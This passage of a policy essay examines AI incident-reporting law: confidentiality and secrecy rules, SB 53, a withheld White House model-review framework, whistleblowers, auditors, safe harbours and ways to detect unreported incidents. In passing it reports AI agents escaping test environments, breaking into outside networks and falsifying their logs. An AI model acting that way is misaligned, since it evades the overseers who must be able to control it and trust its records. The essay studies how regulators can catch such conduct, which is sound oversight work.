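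The list doesn't mention other states, foreign regulators or victims. If a Californian developer's AI agent broke into an Ohio hospital's network, the statute wouldn't expressly let officials send the report to Ohio. A better rule would let the regulator give any victim the facts needed to repair its systems and share full reports with other regulators that promise the same protection.

SB 53 has a separate rule for documents that developers must publish, such as safety frameworks. A developer may redact them to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. But it doesn't have to send that version to the state, so officials may know that a passage is missing without knowing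 whether the developer had a good reason to remove it.

### The SEC's cyber-incident rule

The SEC's four-day rule for public companies, in force since December 2023, treats security secrecy and commercial confidentiality differently. A company that decides on Monday that a cybersecurity incident is material to investors must publish a description of the incident by Friday, including its nature, scope and timing, and its likely effect on the business.

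The company can't delay disclosure to avoid pleasing a competitor or embarrassing its managers. It can leave out technical details about its systems or planned response if revealing them would make the problem harder to fix.

A company can delay disclosure only if the US attorney general finds that disclosing would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety and tells the SEC in writing. The delay can last up to 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30. In extraordinary circumstances involving national security, the attorney general can add up to 60 more. Any further delay needs an order from the SEC.

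AT&T used this procedure in 2024. It learned on 19 April that someone claimed to have copied its call records, which turned out to cover nearly all its mobile customers. In May and June the Justice Department approved delays in disclosure, and AT&T told the public on 12 July.

The SEC's approach to delayed filings is a good model for AI incidents, with one change. An SEC filing is public, so delaying it also keeps most other authorities from learning about the incident through it. An AI law can require the developer to tell the regulator at once, and let an official postpone publication for a fixed period while engineers repair the weakness.

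### The unpublished federal framework

In 2026, the White House made secrecy part of its main programme for reviewing new models. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

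The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government would choose these partners together. This access would be subject to confidentiality, intellectual-property and nondisclosure terms. The order therefore protects the government's tests through security secrecy and the company's model through commercial confidentiality.

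Officials finished the framework by 1 August but didn't publish it. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. On 4 August the administration told a few companies that it would not release the document, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* quoted a White House spokesperson as telling reporters that unclassified material wasn't necessarily for everyone.

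Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under FOIA on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The group also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was using (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

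On 30 October, the government said that all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, were exempt. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises its list:

| Record | Length | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 pages | National security; a cybersecurity statute; internal deliberation and legal privilege |
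| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 pages | Internal deliberation and legal privilege |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 pages | National security; the cybersecurity statute; confidential business information |

The national-security claim for the framework is hard to reconcile with earlier reports that it was unclassified, because Exemption 1 applies only to classified material. Parts of the framework may have been classified all along, or officials may have classified it later, which Executive Order 13526 allows even after a FOIA request if a senior official takes part. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's claims as of early November.

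The messages about trusted partners carry both labels. The government says it derived the names from confidential customer lists that developers had submitted for national security purposes. A list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking tool could also help an attacker, so the security claim is plausible.

There is a good case for keeping the tests themselves secret. Hickok, a critic of the programme, accepts in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) that publishing the benchmark could show adversaries which attacks the government can't detect. But she objects that even some developers may lack the clearances to see how officials judge their models. Semafor's *View: The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* adds that early access could give the government an advantage in both cyberattack and defence, which it would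 want to keep private anyway.

These arguments support hiding test questions and detailed results, but they don't justify the government hiding its review procedure. An attacker would learn little from knowing who reviews a model, how long the review takes, how officials choose trusted partners, or whether a company can appeal.

Secrecy about the procedure also has drawbacks. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that this secrecy favours the large companies that have read the rules. Semafor reported industry concern that companies outside the briefings might not volunteer for a review they know so little about. Signatories of the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) ranged from Public Citizen, a consumer group, to the R Street Institute, which favours free markets.

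The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, goes further and calls the programme a licensing system in practice. It notes that OpenAI limited its June launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, two weeks after the export controls on Anthropic. The executive order says it authorises no mandatory licence, and a company can decline a request, but one that has just watched the government restrict a rival may not feel free to do so. If a review can affect who gets a product and when, companies and Congress should be able to read its rules.

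The secrecy also makes it harder for states to rely on federal reporting, because their officials can't judge whether an unpublished document is equivalent to their own incident rules.

Neither the government nor AI companies have to publish the results of the model reviews or confirm that they took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, though OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company had submitted Astra. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) concerns reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its test findings.

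### Different details for different readers

A regulator can share information with some parties and withhold it from others. Kolt and colleagues would reserve training details for governments, so an incident report to a rival developer would describe the dangerous behaviour but leave out the model's design, training methods, computing power and data.

Kolt and colleagues would give details of a dangerous capability to only some government agencies. Reports to rivals and outside experts could omit the developer's name, though the paper acknowledges that readers might identify the developer from the tests it used. Governments would receive reports that name the developer.

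Kolt and colleagues' categories work better for commercial confidentiality than for security secrecy. In their cybersecurity list, only governments would learn which data centres a developer uses, but rivals and outside experts would also receive descriptions of its encryption, physical access controls and patching. A thief would probably find those descriptions at least as useful, and sharing them more widely creates more copies to steal. Kolt and colleagues call for strong information security at government agencies and among outside experts, but they ask rivals only to contribute information of their own.

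Some information also belongs in two categories. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a technique for making a model follow its developer's intentions, which reduces risk but may be a valuable part of the product. A regulator should therefore assess commercial and security harm separately for each part of a document, and apply the restrictions that part needs.

Officials may not need a copy of the most sensitive material. If ten developers each sent a regulator the full design of the systems protecting their model weights, a single breach at the regulator could expose all ten designs. Examiners could instead read the designs at each developer's offices and take away only their conclusions.

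### Sorting six items

The table applies this approach to six things a regulator might ask for. None of them is classified, assuming the developer produced the information itself and isn't working under a government contract.

| Item | Commercial harm from release? | Security harm from release? | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes; it hints at costs and strategy | Rarely | The regulator gets the figure and publishes only whether it exceeds the legal threshold |
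| Release date | Yes, until launch | Rarely | The regulator gets it in confidence, and protection ends at launch |
| A customer's name | Usually | Sometimes | The regulator gets it if it bears on risk, and checks for security harm before sharing it |
| Weight-security architecture | Some | Yes | Examiners inspect it on the developer's premises |
| Biological-risk test result | Some | Yes for the method; usually no for the overall finding | The whole regulator gets the finding, and cleared specialists see the method |
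| Incident timeline | Little | Only for weaknesses that nobody has fixed | The regulator gets all of it, victims get what they need, and the public gets most of it after repairs |

A customer's name is the hardest information to label as a commercial or a security secret without more facts. If the customer is a supermarket using a chatbot, the developer may just not want a rival to approach the customer. If it is a water company with early access to a model that finds software flaws, attackers could learn from its name where to look for systems with unrepaired flaws. If it is an intelligence agency, the government may have classified the relationship.

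Biological-risk results show why a regulator should classify each part of a document separately. A finding that a model gave novices substantial help with a dangerous pathogen warns officials without teaching anyone to make one. The prompts and answers behind that finding might also teach someone how. If the developer marks an entire 80-page report secret because three pages contain a laboratory method, most of the regulator's staff won't see the warning.

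Companies are most likely to misuse a secrecy or confidentiality label on an incident timeline. The timeline might show that engineers noticed an intrusion on 3 May and managers told nobody until 20 June. That would embarrass the company, but it wouldn't help a competitor build a better model. If the entry for 5 May identifies an unpatched software flaw, the regulator can release the rest of the timeline and withhold that entry until the flaw is fixed.

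### When a label hides embarrassment

Critics object that calling information secret or confidential can protect the people who withhold it. The best-known American example is *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). A military aircraft testing secret electronic equipment had crashed in Georgia, and the widows of three civilians on board sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, saying the flight and its equipment were secret. The Supreme Court accepted this without any judge reading the report. The report, which the government declassified decades later, described maintenance failures but gave no details of the secret equipment.

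In 2005, an appeals court refused to reopen the case because it wasn't convinced that the Air Force had deceived anyone. But secrecy can cause this problem even when officials don't lie, if they label a whole document secret without asking which parts need to be.

Executive Order 13526 forbids officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or error, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. If they have significant doubts about whether information needs to be classified, they must not classify it. These are good rules, but people outside the government can rarely tell when officials break them, and judges tend to defer to officials' predictions of damage to national security.

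FOIA adds some outside scrutiny. In a lawsuit, a court can require the government to list each document it is withholding and explain why, in a document called a Vaughn index. Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) asked for this index in advance, along with how much of each document was secret and how the secret material was distributed through the text. The index did not lead to the release of the White House framework, but it did reveal the framework's title, date and length, and the contradiction over whether it was classified.

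Judges can also make agencies separate facts from opinions. Law360's *DHS Can Withhold Some Border Search Records, Judge Says* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a federal judge let immigration officials withhold parts of an internal assessment of border searches. The judge did not let them withhold a factual spreadsheet about travellers on the same grounds. Officials hadn't properly considered whether they could extract and release the facts. The same approach could separate the dates in an incident report from officials' advice about what to do next.

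*Argus Leader* weakened the limits on commercial confidentiality claims, because a company's habit of keeping information private now matters more than the harm from releasing it. Frontier developers keep almost everything private. An AI law can avoid this problem by setting its own standard for publication, such as requiring the company to identify a specific competitive harm, and by not accepting reputational damage as a reason to withhold information.

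The regulator could require developers to justify each passage they want kept secret, with an expiry date for each. Marking every page of every report as confidential would then take a lot of work. The regulator's staff should make the final decision on claims of commercial confidentiality after hearing from the company, and a court should be able to review that decision.

The Center for American Progress would also require the government to disclose any restriction it places on a model, and let companies challenge the restriction in court. It worries that a secret process could favour the president's allies. In its hypothetical example, officials give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse the other. Nobody has shown that anything like this has happened, but outsiders can't rule it out if the government can keep its list of trusted partners secret.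 Officials could reduce that concern without publicly naming vulnerable organisations by publishing the selection criteria and letting cleared congressional staff see the names.

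## Checking that disclosure is complete

A regulator that keeps developers' reports confidential can't rely on journalists or rivals to notice what a report leaves out. It has to find the gaps itself, and it can also try to give developers more reason to report information than to hide it.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting developers to manage risks while government bodies verify their claims. Officials can't yet verify much because they have no right to the test data behind the quarterly summaries, and the paper acknowledges that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models.

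| Source of information | What it can see | Who pays | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | Whatever they come across at work | The developer, as their employer | They fear for their jobs, or see only part of the picture |
| Outside auditors | Records the developer has to show them | Usually the developer | They want the developer to hire them again |
| Resident evaluators | Daily work and unreleased models | Depends on the scheme | They grow close to colleagues, or managers keep them out of meetings |
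| Government examiners | Whatever the law lets them inspect | Taxpayers, or a levy on developers | They lack skills, or hope for a job at the company |
| Investigators | Logs and witnesses for one event | Usually the government | Someone has deleted or altered the logs |

### Whistleblowers

An engineer who ran a test knows whether the company described it honestly. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who tells the authorities about a suspected violation of any law, including SB 53. SB 53 adds protection for employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk even if nobody has broken the law.

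An employee's protection therefore depends partly on what the company has to report. If managers hide a critical safety incident, they break the law, and anyone on the staff can tell the authorities. The water-utility test isn't a critical safety incident, so a salesperson who disclosed it would probably have no protection under these rules. To be protected, a safety engineer would need reasonable cause to believe that the test showed a danger large enough to count as a catastrophic risk. A wider disclosure duty would protect more employees, while an answer-only rule would protect fewer, because a developer that nobody has questioned may lawfully stay silent.

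The law protects a safety employee fairly well once she gets to court. If she shows that her warning contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The California Legislature also told judges deciding whether to block retaliation to consider the retaliation's effect on other employees who might speak up.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies several gaps. The law doesn't cover contractors, who often do safety testing, or outside evaluators. The law also leaves unclear how many employees count as responsible for incident risk. The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000, though an employee can also sue for damages. If an employee reports a danger that breaks no law, the attorney general has no clear mandate to act. California's November recommendations would extend the protections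 to contractors.

SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to the employee who made the report and quarterly reports to directors. Illinois's law has the same features. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents them as an advance on California, although SB 53 already had them. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, but LawAI notes that the state's general whistleblower law covers contractors and dangers to even a single person.

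The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect people who take warnings to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, employees who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and twice their lost pay. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, argues that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage current and former staff from approaching the government. The bill was still in committee in June 2026 and will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January.

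Even a well-protected employee may not realise that a report is missing, because few engineers see what their company files. A regulator could require developers to show safety staff the filings that concern their work. LawAI points out that SB 53 already gives companies a reason to tell staff when they have reported an incident, because doing so avoids unnecessary complaints to the attorney general.

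*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) explains that users and victims can reveal omissions too. California lets the public report critical safety incidents, but while Cal OES must review developers' reports, it may ignore the public's, which are more likely to describe something a developer left out.

### Outside auditors

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that no other state does this. California and New York make large developers describe how they use outside assessors. In *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, Latham & Watkins distinguishes this from requiring an audit.

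The Illinois auditor might not check whether the developer reported every incident. In an earlier text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audit covers the section on safety frameworks, public statements and quarterly summaries, but the duty to report critical safety incidents is in another section. Levi and colleagues think the audit in the enacted version covers the developer's obligations under the Act, while the law firm Wilson Sonsini refers only to the framework requirements. On the narrower reading, an auditor could approve a developer's written procedure for handling incidents without looking for unreported ones.

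The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The earlier text bars either from having a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. But an auditor that wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. The developer must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, though it may forbid copying and note-taking.

The state then receives a redacted report, and under the earlier text it gets a redacted version even if it asks for the report. Officials could therefore learn that the auditor found a problem without learning what it was. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years, so an investigator could still seek it later. The legislature should give the regulator access to the full report.

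The White House accord requires less. The external auditor would report to a committee of the company's own board, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord doesn't establish a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method. A conscientious board might make managers report an incident they had hidden, but the accord doesn't require the board to do so.

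Federal officials have discussed going further. According to MeriTalk, Scott Kupor, vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, told CNBC in October that auditors could report to boards while the government kept the power to verify compliance. A discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would have the federal government license and oversee the auditors, according to DLA Piper. An auditor that ignored obvious omissions would then risk losing its license, although the developer would still be its client.

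### People inside the company

Governor Newsom's September order raised the idea of resident evaluators, outsiders who work at a developer for months or years. An auditor might read the developer's inventory of internal models once a year, but a resident could notice between audits that engineers had begun relying on a model still listed as experimental.

If the company pays the resident evaluators, it can also decline to renew their contracts, and SB 53 wouldn't protect them from retaliation. A law that creates these positions should let residents contact the regulator without the company's permission and bar the company from dismissing them for it. It should also guarantee them access to logs and meetings, because they would learn little without it.

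Government examiners have less reason to please the company. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have them test models and keep a standing team that inspects each developer's safety practices, like the Federal Reserve's teams at the largest banks. Testing can show that a model crossed a danger threshold and the developer did nothing, while an inspection can show that the developer never ran a test it had promised.

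Private auditors could join later, once the government certified that enough competent firms existed. ARI proposes several protections against capture:

- Developers would pay private auditors through a fund that the regulator controls.
- A cap would limit how much of an auditor's revenue could come from one developer.
- Auditors and government examiners would rotate, with restrictions on moving to jobs at the developers they examine.
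- In the final phase, the developer would choose one auditor for each type of risk and the government would assign another. A marked difference between their findings would trigger a review.

These are good protections, but rotation has a drawback, because an examiner may need a year to understand a developer's systems well enough to notice what is missing. Overlapping examiners' terms would help.

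Random sampling works for finding bad loans, but serious AI incidents may be too rare for it. If an examiner had picked 3,000 at random from the 140,000 or so test runs in which Anthropic found its three breaches, the sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of them. The examiner would do better to use software to search all the logs for connections to outside computers, and then read whatever it flagged.

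### Investigations and preserved logs

A tip, an audit or an inspection may suggest, but not prove, that a developer has hidden something. The regulator then needs investigators who can take logs, rerun tests, and question staff who face penalties for lying. The government should pay for this work, directly or through a levy, so that the developer can't choose its own investigator or limit the questions. GovAI found that the voluntary investigations of 2026 left important questions unanswered.

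Investigators depend on evidence developers hold. A duty to preserve logs isn't enough if agents can falsify them, as some did in the Hugging Face attack. Developers should therefore log agents' actions to a system the agents can't change.

Developers could send the regulator a digital fingerprint of each day's logs, a short code calculated from the files. The code reveals nothing about the files' contents, so the regulator could hold thousands of these codes without storing any secrets. If anyone later altered the files, they would no longer match the code. The codes wouldn't show whether the logs were complete in the first place, so an examiner would still have to check what the system records.

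### What it costs to hide an incident

A developer with $36.5 billion in annual revenue takes in $100 million a day. If it hides a reportable incident and has a 50% chance of being caught, its expected penalty under SB 53's $1 million maximum is $500,000, or about seven minutes' revenue. Under the EU's maximum of 3% of turnover, which would be $1.095 billion, the expected penalty is about $548 million, or five and a half days' revenue.

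The true cost of hiding incidents could be higher for several reasons. New York and Illinois allow penalties of up to $3 million for each violation after the first, so hiding 20 incidents could cost $58 million there, compared with $20 million in California. Victims could also bring ordinary negligence claims, although, according to Wilson Sonsini, the New York and Illinois laws expressly create no private right to sue over violations of the laws themselves. A developer that covers up incidents might also lose customers, staff and the regulator's trust.

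The expected fine is also probably lower than these figures, because regulators and courts rarely impose the maximum. If they imposed a fifth of the maximum, the expected fine would fall to $100,000 in California and about $110 million in the EU.

Suppose reporting an incident would cost a developer $100 million, perhaps because it would have to suspend a product for a day. If the developer hides the incident and is caught, it pays the $100 million plus a fine. Reporting is cheaper than hiding only if the chance of being caught is greater than $100 million divided by the sum of $100 million and the fine.

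| Maximum fine | Chance of being caught that makes reporting cheaper |
|---|---|
| $1 million (California) | More than 99% |
| $3 million (later violations in New York and Illinois) | More than 97% |
| $1.095 billion (EU) | More than 8% |

No combination of auditors and whistleblowers will give a regulator a 99% chance of catching a hidden incident. California therefore needs much larger fines, or a way to reduce what developers lose by reporting incidents.

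### Rewarding firms that report themselves

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed how a lower penalty for confessing can save the state money without weakening the law. Suppose a violation carries a $1 million fine and the state catches half of all violators. A company that stays silent will pay $500,000 on average. If the fine for confessing is slightly less than that, violators will confess. They pay about as much as they would have expected to pay by staying silent, so the deterrent barely changes, but the state doesn't have to investigate them. Companies that dislike risk also benefit, because they pay a known fine instead of risking a larger one.

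The theory needs some adjustment for AI because many reportable events aren't violations. If an agent escapes despite reasonable safeguards, the developer may owe no fine, so a discount on fines gives it no reason to report. It may worry more about a lawsuit or a product suspension. If the danger is low enough, the regulator could let a developer that reports promptly keep part of its service running during repairs.

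Suppose this cuts the cost of reporting in the example above from $100 million to $50 million. The developer still expects to lose $50.5 million by hiding (half of $101 million), so even California's small fine is now just enough to make it report.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered this kind of reward under its Audit Policy since 1995. A company can avoid the part of the fine that reflects the seriousness of a violation if it finds the violation through a systematic audit, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it, normally within 60 days. The company must also disclose the violation before the EPA would probably have found it. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that cause serious actual harm. The EPA can still collect whatever the company saved by breaking the law.

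Researchers have examined the policy by comparing its records with the EPA's enforcement data:

- Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared violations that companies disclosed with those that the EPA found itself. The disclosed ones were typically minor, and often concerned missing reports or records.
- Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, studied which facilities disclosed violations. Those that had recently faced enforcement measures were more likely to do so, as were those that received immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed.
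- Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, followed what happened afterwards. Facilities that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves improved their compliance and environmental performance, and regulators shifted enforcement away from them.

These studies don't prove that the policy caused the improvements, because companies chose whether to disclose, and those that did may already have been planning to improve. They do suggest that leniency works best alongside enforcement. They also suggest that if disclosure leads to fewer inspections, an AI developer could report a few trivial incidents to keep examiners away from a serious one. An AI regulator should therefore reduce fines for disclosure without reducing inspections.

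The Aviation Safety Reporting System protects individuals who report, rather than companies. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to send it accounts of unsafe events. The reports go to NASA, which removes the names, rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which enforces the rules. If someone broke a rule unintentionally and filed a report within ten days, the FAA won't fine them or suspend their licence, though it may still record the violation. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents, or people the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

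The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, which are good for discovering new hazards, but NASA warns against using them to calculate how often events happen. People choose whether to report, NASA doesn't verify most accounts, and airline pilots file far more than other groups. The offer of immunity probably biases the sample further, because a pilot who thinks a controller saw their mistake has more to gain from filing.

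The closest equivalent in AI would let engineers send accounts of near misses to a body that can't punish them or their employer. SAFE, an existing AI scheme, doesn't offer this. According to TinyFish's *What the Evidence List Actually Defines*, its reports go to the alliance that runs it, and it has no formal safe harbour. Such a system would work less well in AI because there are only a few frontier developers, so readers could often guess which company a report described even if it gave no names.

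### A safe harbour for AI developers

Kolt and colleagues would protect developers from liability that results from taking part in a reporting scheme, because a frank report could help somebody sue them. GovAI recommends pilot schemes first. ARI opposes any immunity for developers, but it would never penalise a developer just for making a truthful disclosure, and would protect one that corrects its own filing in good faith.

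The main argument against a broad safe harbour is that victims and prosecutors would lose evidence. If an agent deletes a hospital's patient records, the hospital may need the developer's logs to show whose agent did it and whether engineers had ignored a warning. If the developer could make those logs unusable in court by including them in a report, its disclosure would weaken the hospital's case. A prosecutor could face the same problem in proving that managers knew about the danger.

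American law on air crashes offers a compromise. People suing for damages can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of a crash as evidence, but they can use the facts its investigators collected. An AI law could likewise keep a developer's frank analysis of its mistakes out of evidence in civil suits, while leaving its logs, dates and witnesses available to victims.

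A reasonable safe harbour would reduce or cancel the regulator's own fines if the developer:

- reported before the deadline, and before it knew that the regulator or a victim had discovered the incident;
- preserved the logs, warned the victims and fixed the problem;
- hadn't acted deliberately, hidden anything or repeatedly ignored the same weakness.

Anthropic would probably have qualified for a reduction on its three breaches, since it found and reported them itself. OpenAI would have failed the first condition in the Hugging Face case, because the victim had already announced the attack. A smaller reduction might still make sense there, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible. Offering no reduction would have given the company less reason to admit the agents were its own.

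Victims could still sue under this narrow safe harbour, so developers would keep much of their legal risk and some might stay silent. This is acceptable if the law already requires the report and punishes concealment heavily, because the safe harbour then only has to encourage prompt, detailed reports. If reporting were voluntary, or fines were as small as California's, the safe harbour would have to offer developers more protection, and victims would lose more as a result.

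### Signs that reports are missing

From January 2027, Cal OES must give the legislature and governor a yearly summary of critical safety incidents, and the attorney general must give them one on employees' warnings. If the summaries show many warnings but almost no incidents, legislators should ask what the companies left out. A regulator can look for similar signs in its own files, though each could have an innocent explanation.

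| Sign | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reports a near miss | The law doesn't require it | Whether developers' own monitors recorded any |
| The press reports incidents before developers file | The deadline hadn't passed | When the company's staff first knew |
| A developer sends an identical summary every quarter | Nothing important changed | Whether it trained new models or gave existing ones more access |
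| One developer files nearly all the reports | It searches harder than the others | How many of their logs the others search |
| Auditors never find a problem | The developer complies | Whether the auditors read raw logs or only policies |

A regulator with examiners can also estimate how many incidents it is missing, with a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose a developer reports 12 escapes in a quarter. Examiners search the logs without looking at those reports and find 10 escapes, 6 of which the developer had reported. If the developer also reported about 60% of the escapes the examiners didn't find, its 12 reports imply a total of about 20. The developer and the examiners found 16 different escapes between them, so about four remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because escapes that are hard for the developer to notice are likely to be hard for the examiners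 to notice too.
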